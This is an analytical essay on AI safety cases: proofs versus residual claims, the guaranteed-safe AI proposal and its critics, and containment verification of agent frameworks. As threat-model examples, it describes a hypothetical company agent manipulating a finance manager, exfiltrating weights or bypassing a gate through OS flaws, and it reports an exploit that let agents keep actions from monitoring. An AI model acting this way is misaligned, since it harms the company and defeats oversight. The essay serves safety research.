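# Whether the claims that cannot be proved carry most of the risk in AI safety cases

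## Safety cases, proofs and the claims that proofs leave over

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace, car making, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it. Since 2024, AI researchers and companies have tried to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

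Mathematical proof can settle some of the claims in a safety case. Others have to rest on testing, judgement or informal argument, such as the claim that a chatbot will not talk its users into something dangerous. Critics of the proof-based approach think the main risk of catastrophe is that a claim nobody can prove turns out to be false. These claims concern what the AI persuades people of, what its authorized users do with it, and whether its designers wrote down the right rules. Defenders answer that a proof still removes a whole kind of failure and leaves less to argue about informally.

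### How a safety case divides

Many safety cases follow a format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out for AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some object. Evidence is anything that establishes a fact people can trust, such as a test result, a proof or a record from the field. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim they support. In a traditional safety case, the top claim might be that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe. Engineers divide it into subclaims about components, processes and operating conditions, and keep dividing until evidence can support each one directly.

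A safety case can easily leave out the argument that links its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without such an argument. That matters because a run of failed attacks in testing could mean either that the model is harmless or that the testers weren't very good.

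A system can be "acceptably safe" and still pose some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that brought the method into the field, uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. A sound safety case can therefore leave some risk, and it makes sense to ask which of its claims carry that risk.

### What a proof establishes

A machine-checked proof is a chain of logical steps, each of which a computer program has verified. For an engineered system, it establishes that if certain assumptions *A* hold, then the design *D* satisfies the specification *S*, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. The proof covers every situation that the assumptions allow, including those no tester would have thought of.

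The proof does not establish that *A* is true of the real world, that *S* captures what people wanted, or that the system that actually runs matches *D*. Systems engineers describe part of this gap by distinguishing verification from validation. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, defines verification for AI as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" A proof is the strictest form of verification, but it does not help with validation.

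A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct, without itself being proved, for the proof's conclusion to be true of the deployed system. It usually includes the hardware, the proof checker and a lot of ordinary software that people rarely think about. For example, Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) that OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing the barriers around its own models. The flaw would let an attacker run code on affected systems. A proof about a barrier that used Brotli would have depended on the assumption that the tool worked.

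A proven subclaim is one that rests on a proof of this kind. A residual claim is any claim that still needs testing, judgement or informal argument, including the assumptions of the proofs.

### World model, specification, verifier

Most of the debate about proofs for advanced AI concerns one proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers attach a quantitative guarantee to an AI system. The guarantee has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a proof. Where a full proof is out of reach, the certificate can instead give an upper bound on the probability of a violation,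 or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows.

A verifier needs a world model because, without one, it can only check relations between inputs and outputs. It could check that a program never issues a command outside a given list, but proving that the program never causes anyone to be injured also requires a description of how commands lead to injuries. That description can't be derived from physics alone. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law, so the modeller has to infer them from data.

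People are the hardest part of the world to model. The proposal is to define a set of possible behaviours for each person, rather than predict what they will do, and to require the verifier to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. This is a sound overapproximation if the set includes everything a person might really do, even if it also includes much that no one would. But a larger set makes the proof harder to get. If the model lets a listener respond to advice in any way at all, including disastrously, very little advice will pass verification.

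World models can also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include that uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in a thousand and the proof covers a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is about 37 percent. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that. The value of ε itself comes from data and judgement.

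Specifications range in difficulty from easy to perhaps impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues grade them from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts. Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance in robots. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the circumstances. The word "harm" is also vague in borderline cases. Requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful replaces one difficulty with another, because checking this would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

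The paper responds to the objection that the world is too complicated for this approach by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and someone has to defend it by means other than proof.

### Claims that must all hold, and lines of support that can stand in for each other

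Writers on assurance use the word "leg" in two ways that call for different arithmetic. A leg can be a subclaim that must hold for the top claim to hold, like one leg of a three-legged stool. It can also be one of several parallel lines of support for the same claim, as when a proof and a long test campaign both show that a braking system works. Here, "subclaim" refers to the first meaning and "argument leg" to the second.

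If the top claim needs every subclaim, it can fail through any one of them. For subclaims that fail with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*k*</sub>, the chance that at least one fails is at least the largest of these and at most their sum. If the failures are independent, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>), so for two subclaims that each fail one time in a hundred, it is about one in fifty.

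Parallel support has the opposite effect, because the claim loses its support only if every leg fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give an engineering example in which two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/*n*, have a combined rate of at most 1/*n*² if their failures are independent. If each fails at most one time in a hundred, both fail together at most one time in ten thousand. The same rule applies to argument legs when each would be enough alone, but the reduction in risk depends mainly on their independence. For example, if a proof and a test campaign start from the same misreading of what the brakes are for, both will be wrong.

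A proof can support a safety case in two ways. It can serve as an extra argument leg, strengthening a claim that already had some support. Or it can serve as the support for one necessary subclaim, in which case it can make that subclaim nearly certain but does not make the other necessary subclaims any more certain.

### An agent with four subclaims

Take an AI agent that works for a company and has access to its email, its files and its payment system. The top claim is that the agent will not cause serious harm in this job. The safety case divides it into four subclaims, all of which must hold:

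1. The agent's actions stay within policy.
2. The policy is the right one.
3. The agent's words do not manipulate people.
4. The agent's authorized users do not misuse it.

Suppose the policy allows payments only to suppliers on an approved list and forbids sending files outside the company. A gate between the agent and its tools can check every request against these rules, and a programmer can prove that the gate never lets a forbidden request through. The proof is possible because the rules describe a boundary-enforceable property, one that a program can check from the actions an AI sends through an interface, without interpreting the AI's words.

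The gate does not stop an email that persuades the finance manager to add a fraudulent supplier to the list, because sending email is allowed and the payment that follows goes to an approved recipient. It also does not stop misuse by an authorized user, meaning anyone the system is meant to obey, whether operator, customer or insider. For example, an executive with full authority could tell the agent to pay a relative's firm, already on the list, for work that nobody did. The policy may also be incomplete, for example if it restricts who gets paid but mistakenly omits a limit on how much.

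Even staying within policy can be proved only in part, because the proof assumes that every action goes through the gate. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. A proof about the monitor would not have covered actions that never reached it. A real safety case would also need an argument that the list of four is complete, since it leaves out, for example, theft of the model by outsiders.

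### Three meanings of "dominate"

People who assert that unproved claims dominate the risk of such a system may mean any of three things.

The statement that unproved claims carry most of the risk is most naturally read as being about risk share. Let *r*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability of serious harm through channel *i*. When these probabilities are small, the total *R* is roughly their sum, and the share of a channel is *r*<sub>*i*</sub>/*R*. If a proof cuts the risk of policy violations almost to nothing, the share of manipulation and misuse goes up while their risk level, the absolute probability of harm through them, stays the same. Unproved claims can therefore carry nearly all the remaining risk because the proof succeeded. Moreover, a correct proof can mislead only through its assumptions, which are residual claims by definition, so residual claims taken together carry all the remaining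 risk in every safety case. To avoid being trivially true, the statement has to name particular channels, such as persuasion, misuse and a wrong specification, and be about how much of the risk ran through them before anyone proved anything.

"Dominate" can also refer to uncertainty. The company may have decades of figures on fraud by employees and almost none on manipulation by AI. Manipulation could then account for most of the uncertainty in an estimate of total harm, even if fraud contributes more expected harm. A regulator deciding how far to trust the safety case will care about that uncertainty.

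The remaining meaning concerns where further effort lowers risk most. This depends on how far *r*<sub>*i*</sub> falls for one more unit of work on channel *i*. A large channel can offer little reduction per unit of work because nobody knows how to shrink it. If misuse carried most of the risk but no available measure reduced it, the next month of engineering might still be better spent on the gate. So a defender can be right about what to work on even if a critic is right about how the risk is divided among the channels.

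### Where practice stands

Formal methods are one of the seven families of evidence that Lee and colleagues list, and safety cases for frontier models rely mostly on the other six. This is because a large language model's capabilities emerge from training and its developers discover them afterwards, whereas engineers design an aircraft controller to a specification. Lee and colleagues describe a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, and its evidence has to come from evaluations because the model is too opaque for analysis to provide it. Dalrymple and colleagues, who want far more proof than this, accept that formal verification is hard even for relatively simple programs. The *Singapore Consensus* cautions more generally that the science of building trustworthy AI does not yet cover all the risks.

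Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, think the frontier work relies too heavily on one kind of empirical evidence. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step. In much of the frontier literature, the argument is instead that a finished model is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it.

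Developers have nonetheless moved towards safety cases quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning a model learns from rewards for what it does.) The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Its guidelines deal with alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they cover only reinforcement learning. They leave out deployment, where an agent meets most of the people it might manipulate and most of the users who might misuse it. The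 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubted that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a process, alongside layered safeguards and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four claims are empirical, and the evidence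 for them will come from training records, test results and monitoring logs.

The newest proposal is similar. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI's suggested criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirement.

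## The case that unproved claims carry most of the risk

The critics' case is a weakest-link argument: a system is only as safe as its least secure part. Critics have mostly made it piecemeal, in essays, talks and comment threads about the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. Put as strongly as possible, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe needs only one open channel.
2. Most of the risk of catastrophe runs through people and meaning: persuasion, misuse by authorized users and wrong specifications.
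3. No proof about a component of the system covers those channels.
4. So proofs leave most of the risk in place.

For the critique's conclusion to follow, its second premise must be that most of the risk runs through people and meaning. People often state the premise more loosely, as the claim that the gravest channels do, but a channel can be grave, in the sense that harm through it would be enormous, and still be so unlikely that it adds little to the total risk. If people and meaning account for 80 percent of the risk and proofs eliminate everything else, the total falls by a fifth. It falls by less if an adversary who meets a proven barrier switches to one of the channels left open.

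Some of the strongest advocates of proof also believe that one open channel is enough for a powerful AI to cause harm. Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match human experts at any task. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough" and that the harm has to be physically impossible. Omohundro wrote that he expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every vulnerability, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) by Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that everything that matters must be proved safe. Critics reply that some of what matters most can't be proved safe, so proof can't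 provide the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro promise.

### Dickson: a proof is about a model

Andrew Dickson made the argument at length in an August 2024 essay, which Ammann counts as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson starts from the fact that a proof is about symbols. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check that bugs in the lander's code would not make its software fail. They did not prove anything about the descent itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer.

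Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80 percent. He adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from roughly 50 percent to roughly 40, a worthwhile gain but far from a guarantee of landing. The example gives the share of risk that came from the part of the mission that could be proved correct. The weakest-link critique depends on figures of this kind, but Dickson offers no equivalent for advanced AI.

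Companies have invested millions of dollars in making self-driving cars safe, and engineers use formal methods to check the models on board. Still, no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, because those models only roughly approximate the road.

Dickson thinks that getting the data for a better model is a serious obstacle in its own right. A modeller would need to know a person's state in great detail to predict exactly how an AI's output will affect them. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson infers that nobody will have the data for strong guarantees about people any time soon.

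He then argues that guarantees are least available where people most want them, because the most serious threats all eventually involve an AI interacting with complex surroundings that include people. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot's answers can't spread misinformation. A user might post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer doesn't know whose minds to model. It is also unclear what the proof should rule out, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

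Dickson doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time. He accepts that it will get better at proving theorems, but he thinks writing the model and the specification is harder. Experts have already put something like millions of hours into that work, and he thinks AGI would amount to having more experts. If finishing it takes a superintelligence, help would come too late. He also doubts that users could tell whether a proof applied to the system they were using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way to check that it is the program the proof covers.

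Part of this overstates what a proof requires. Ammann points out that a world model can be a sound overapproximation, which doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen and so doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. This seems a good answer for a power grid but a poor one for persuasion. Ammann largely concedes the point about persuasion. She says her approach is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, and that it is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out over a large population. This is probably the most important concession in the exchange for the critics, because a leading defender is accepting much of their third premise.

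Ammann and Dickson also disagree about how much certainty a guarantee needs. She says he wrongly treats certainty and mere estimates as the only options, since a proof can also establish an upper limit on a probability. In the discussion under his essay, Dickson answered that even a 1 percent chance of producing a bioweapon is too high when a single failure is catastrophic and someone is trying to cause it. That shows only that the limit has to be very low. He argues more convincingly that modelling such threats well enough for a weak guarantee is probably almost as hard as doing so for a strong one.

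### Hatfield-Dodds: the problem has moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticizes the same proposals from a software-testing perspective in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs by randomized search, and estimates that a million developers use it. He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper and turned down an offer to be a co-author.

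He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification that describes what a system does, the implementation that does it, and what happens in reality. A proof shows only that the implementation matches the specification.

His first objection is that large models are far too big to verify, since formal tools can't usefully handle even a few billion parameters. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that her camp wants to check a large model's outputs against a separate world model, and that nobody in it is trying to prove things about the model's weights. The objection therefore has little force against them.

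Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is to that plan. He says that anyone who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has the problem and has "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince everyone else that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent their time on threat modelling instead, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

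How much it helps to move the problem into the proof's description of the world depends on how easily that description can be checked. For the earlier payment gate, the description is short, and an accountant could check most of it. For an email that might persuade the finance manager to approve a fraudulent supplier, the description would have to cover how the manager would respond. Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof achieves little for the email, but his remark doesn't show that this is also true of the payment gate.

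The third idea Hatfield-Dodds criticizes in the talk is that AI should write verified software for people to use in place of general-purpose AI. He likes the software but doubts that it can replace the AI. He argues that explicit programs won't outperform machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using learned systems for those tasks, and someone will have to deal with the risks. He also thinks a world with only AI tools, and no agents, would be unstable, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks the tool for the best next action, has a robot carry it out, and repeats.

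He says he likes formal methods and wants them in a portfolio with other approaches, but he objects to overclaiming. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro about proofs for DNA synthesis machines, which he thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro says this misreads the proposal.

Hatfield-Dodds made the complaint more specific in a comment under Ammann's reply. He wrote that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but talk about current or near-future frontier AI when they argue that guarantees are important. He admitted that these are often different advocates. But Ammann's reply covers both kinds of case, recommending the approach for electrical grids and supply chains and saying it addresses AI that may be able to exploit human psychology.

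She connects the two by proposing to keep the powerful AI in containment and use it only for tasks whose results people can verify. This makes her position consistent, but it leaves open how much of what people want from frontier AI could be done in containment. Another commenter asked roughly what fraction of economically valuable work this would cover. The fraction matters a lot because people would presumably do the rest of the work with AI that has no such guarantee.

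Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that monitoring a system while it runs would be "entirely pointless" if its developers really had a guarantee. This is less convincing, because a proof depends on assumptions about the world, and a monitor can detect that one of them has stopped being true.

### The bet on an unpickable lock

In the same comment Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration and "perhaps lose my bet". He had made the bet in 2024, in the discussion of a list of projects by Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI* (an essay with the same main title as Tegmark's talk). One of the projects was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail, and called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Omohundro declined to bet.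 One of Dalrymple's co-authors, apparently Goldhaber, accepted, and they agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a lock that resists mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
- If the lock exists, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if any attempt succeeds.
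- If it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or if no expert seriously tried to pick it, each side gives half its stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand.

Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000, with a member of the team behind the LessWrong forum as arbiter. At those odds, his opponent breaks even with a one in eleven chance of winning, about 9 percent. In a later comment, the opponent put his chance of winning below 10 percent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He added that he was not conceding, and the thread records no settlement.

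Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covers the defeat of one of the many locks whose builders call them unpickable. That lock would be relevant to the bet only if it had come with a formally verified design. One reader argued in the comments that operating any lock changes something inside it, and that someone outside could measure the change with good enough instruments. This makes it hard to prove that nobody can pick a lock, because the proof depends on which instruments and how much effort its authors count as picking.

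If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, that will be weak evidence that it was impossible, but fair evidence that the agenda is moving slowly. If he loses, that will be strong evidence against Dickson's claim that strong guarantees don't extend to physical objects. It won't be much evidence about persuasion or misuse, since a lock doesn't have to understand what people say to it. The same limit applies to the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research funding agency, which aims to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain. A successful demonstration would answer the charge of vaporware, but not the complaint about closed domains.

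### What would count against the premises

The argument that one open channel is enough for a catastrophe is partly logical, because the top claim depends on every subclaim. It also rests on the empirical belief that an adversary will find whichever channel is open. Evidence that attackers usually give up when they meet a proven barrier would count against this part of the argument. So would evidence that serious harm usually takes several failures together, because preventing any one of them would then prevent the harm.

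The claim that most of the risk depends on people and meaning is entirely empirical, and the critics offer less evidence for it than for their other claims. Neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds estimates the share of the risk involved. Evidence against the claim would be that most severe AI incidents began with an action that a simple checker could have blocked, such as a connection to a forbidden server, and few began with a manipulated person, a malicious user or a badly written rule. Incident records can partly test this, but they are a poor guide to kinds of catastrophe that haven't happened yet.

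The premise that no component proof covers these channels would be false if someone proved a useful limit on the harm an advice system does to its users. The proof would have to use a sound overapproximation of human responses that still lets good advice through. It may also be possible to avoid modelling human responses. Ammann suggests accepting an AI's answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it chooses at most one bit of what it conveys and has very little room to manipulate anyone. Where this works, a proof reduces the risk from persuasion without any theory of psychology, but most of what people ask a chatbot has no single provable answer.

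People can already test the critics' conclusion, that proofs leave most of the risk in place, against ordinary software. In February 2026 the firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries made by CE Labs, which had formally verified some of the code. CE Labs responded that nobody had found a bug in the verified part. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. If CE Labs is right, all the known flaws lay in code that the proofs didn't cover. The critics would predict that, but it is also what anyone would expect if the proofs had worked perfectly. A better test would compare the number and severity of flaws in partly verified libraries with those in similar libraries that have no proofs. If the partly verified ones had far fewer serious flaws, the critics' conclusion would be wrong, at least for cryptographic software.

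## The case that proofs narrow what must be argued informally

Without a proof, a developer who claims that an AI agent will stay within its rules has to argue informally about everything the agent might try. Defenders of proofs say that a proof replaces most of that argument with a short list of stated assumptions. Some of the assumptions may be false, but reviewers know which claims they need to check.

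The company agent from earlier, whose requests go through a gate, shows how much there could be to argue about. Suppose it can make ten kinds of request and takes thirty steps to finish a job. There are then 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of requests. A tester trying a million of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a millionth. Testers therefore try only a sample, which works when the sampled cases resemble the ones that will come up, but an AI trying to get past the gate will look for cases unlike those in the sample.

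We can prove this for all sequences of requests by checking one request at a time. If the gate starts in a safe state, and no request can make it do something forbidden or leave it in an unsafe state, then no sequence can either, however long.

### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

In the workshop paper *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) develop this idea for AI agents. They verify the agentic framework rather than the AI itself. The framework is the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. They compare their method to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when the operators lose control, whatever the cause.

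In their proof, the AI is a procedure with no code inside it, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They declare only that the procedure returns a value of the type "action", so Dafny has to allow for any action at any moment, an assumption known as havoc. A well-behaved model, a badly trained one and one plotting against its operators differ only in which actions they send, and the proof covers every sequence of actions.

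A step is safe if it satisfies the condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), where *s* is the state of the framework before the step, *a* is the action the AI requests, *e* is the event the framework lets out into the world, and *s*′ is the state afterwards. For the company agent, *a* might be a request to pay a supplier £900. The condition holds if the supplier is on the approved list in *s*, or if *e* is a refusal, which has no outside effect. The AI can request any action, because the condition restricts only the framework's response.

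Since the condition can refer to the state, it can also limit totals that build up over time. If *s* records what the agent has spent today, Π can require the total in *s*′ to stay under a cap. Someone who noticed that the earlier policy limited who gets paid but not how much could fix it this way.

### The theorem and what it assumes

The theorem is about two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model, *M*, is a short account of how a safe framework behaves, and the operational model, *I*, describes how the actual framework works. The theorem makes two assumptions:

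1. Every step of *M* satisfies its safety condition, whatever sequence of actions the AI sends.
2. *I* refines *M*. The two start in matching states. Whenever *I* responds to an action, *M* can respond to the same action with a matching event and end in a matching state. And if the step in *M* is safe, the matching step in *I* is safe too.

It follows that every step of *I* is safe, whatever the AI sends. Any run of *I* starts in a state that matches the start of *M*, and each of its steps has a matching step in *M* with the same action. The matching steps form a run of *M*, and every step of that run is safe by the first assumption. The last part of the second assumption then implies that each step of the run of *I* is safe too.

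Dafny checks both assumptions, so they are proven subclaims. To get from *I* to the deployed system, Moon and Varshney need a further assumption that Dafny can't check. This assumption, which they call effect exclusivity, is that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event.

The trusted base then consists of the following:

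- the safety policy
- the rules that say which states and events of the two models match
- effect exclusivity
- the Dafny verifier and compiler
- a small piece of code that passes the AI's actions to the framework

The AI model, its prompts, its training and its strategy are not on the list. This is the defenders' best argument, because people understand the model less than any other part of the system. Moon and Varshney point out that methods that act on the model all depend on facts about its behaviour that nobody can verify. In one experiment they cite, models with hidden bad behaviour kept it through standard safety training. Moon and Varshney expect such methods to become harder to trust as models become more capable, whereas a model's capability doesn't affect whether ordinary code matches its specification.

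However, part of this benefit comes from the gate itself, since a gate that engineers had only tested would also make the agent's intentions matter less. The proof adds assurance that the gate has no gaps the testers missed. A careful review might be enough for a short gate and an agent that only makes honest mistakes, but it would be less reassuring if a very capable AI were searching for a way through.

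### What the theorem rules out for the company agent

Suppose the company runs the model on its own servers and routes all of the agent's actions through a verified gate. The theorem then divides possible failures as follows.

| Failure | Does the theorem rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The agent connects to an unauthorized server | Yes, if the policy lists the permitted servers |
| The agent sends the model's weights to an outsider | Yes for a direct transfer, if no permitted action can read or send them |
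| The agent deletes the company's accounts | Yes, if the interface has no delete action or the policy restricts it |
| The agent deceives the finance manager in an email | No, because the gate doesn't interpret what the email means |
| The agent manipulates the manager into approving a fraudulent supplier | No, for the same reason, and the later payment is within policy |
| The agent exploits a flaw in the operating system | No, because the effect doesn't pass through the gate |

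Moon and Varshney deliberately leave out deception and manipulation. Their method works only for boundary-enforceable properties, and they say that truthfulness and resistance to manipulation need other methods that deal with the model's outputs.

Some failures fall between the two groups. The company's policy forbids sending files outside, and the gate can block attachments, but the agent could describe a file's contents in an email to a customer. A limit on outgoing data would help against large leaks but not small ones. If a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and the gate allows one megabyte of email a day, sending them all would take more than 1,300 years, but the agent could send a password in one sentence.

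Moon and Varshney also dispute the critics' premise that most of the risk involves people and meaning. They say the high-consequence failures that motivate their work, such as theft of weights, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring, are boundary failures because each requires the agent to act across an interface. They give no figures to support this. Their reason is also weaker than it seems, because a harmful action, such as the payment to the fraudulent supplier, can cross the interface without breaking any rule that a program could check.

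Still, a proof can limit the damage from failures it doesn't prevent. If a manipulated manager approves a fraudulent supplier, or a dishonest executive orders the payment, a proven spending cap limits what the company can lose in a day. Persuasion and misuse often do their harm through an action, and a proven limit on the action holds whatever led to it. The critics overlook this when they treat each channel as separate. The limit helps only where the harm has to pass through the interface, so it doesn't help if the agent persuades the manager to make the payment himself.

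### What remains unproved beneath the interface

Effect exclusivity is a demanding condition. It fails if the agent can run Python code outside the framework, has network or file system access that the framework doesn't control, or can exploit a flaw in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets a program gain privileges it shouldn't have and that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026.

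Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which confines a program at the operating-system level. They also rank safety methods by the guarantee each can give. An empirical guarantee covers only tested inputs, a distributional one covers a stated range of likely inputs, and a universal one covers every possible action. They rate their own method as universal and sandboxing as only empirical. But if the framework needs the sandbox to stop the agent from bypassing it, the safety of the deployed system still depends on an empirical claim. It also depends on the AI's capability, because a more capable AI would be better at finding flaws in the sandbox. Moon and Varshney claim only that a more capable AI can't defeat the framework through the modelled interface.

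Moon and Varshney's demonstration is small. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework with about a hundred lines of code, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads files only inside a set folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a fixed number of steps. They didn't prove anything specifically about stolen weights, which would take an interface and a policy written for the purpose. They compiled the verified program from Dafny into Python and tested it on a mixture of permitted and forbidden requests. It let through only the permitted ones, but this is a test result rather than a proof, and the theorem does not cover concurrency, timing or hardware.

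The demonstration also shows that such proofs are becoming easier to produce. Proof engineers used to write them by hand, which took a great deal of labour. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and proofs, and Dafny then checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Some of the specifications contained rules that were trivially true, so people still need to read the specifications to know what has been proved.

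Reduced usefulness may be a bigger drawback. A narrow interface gives a strong guarantee, but Moon and Varshney say the guarantee collapses if the interface lets the agent run any command. To keep the guarantee, the framework's designer has to decide in advance what the agent may do, but many people want agents because they don't know in advance what a job will require.

### Ammann's limited claim

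Ammann defends the wider proposal for guaranteed safe AI, in which the proof also covers effects in the physical world. She argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the proposal deserves serious investment, but says she isn't claiming it will definitely succeed or would solve all of AI risk.

She has in mind AI systems ranging from those that could greatly increase the harm criminals or terrorists can do to those that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. She thinks current testing is probably inadequate for systems at the lower end. A system beyond the upper end could act in ways missing from anyone's world model. Within the range, she relies on containment, which doesn't require changing the AI's goals.

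She also says the approach is best suited to fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, which explains her concessions about chatbots and individual people's actions. A grid operator, for example, can't predict when one household will boil a kettle but can predict the demand of a million households fairly well. She thinks formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable because natural language is so open-ended.

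Within these limits, she shows that a guarantee can require much less knowledge than critics suppose. In one of her examples, an advanced controller, which could be an AI, runs a plant, with a simple controller as backup. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the plant will stay in a state from which the backup could bring it to safety, not that the advanced controller always acts safely. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over. The developer no longer has to argue that the AI understands the plant, but does have to defend the backup and a model of the plant's short-term behavior.

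Another example concerns biology. According to Ammann, Dickson's critique claims that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire body molecule by molecule. She answers that to guarantee that a virus will not infect a human, it is enough to check that no pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells could let it into a cell. This avoids predicting the course of a disease, but she admits that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies and that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The check would still leave other harms to deal with, such as a virus that kills crops.

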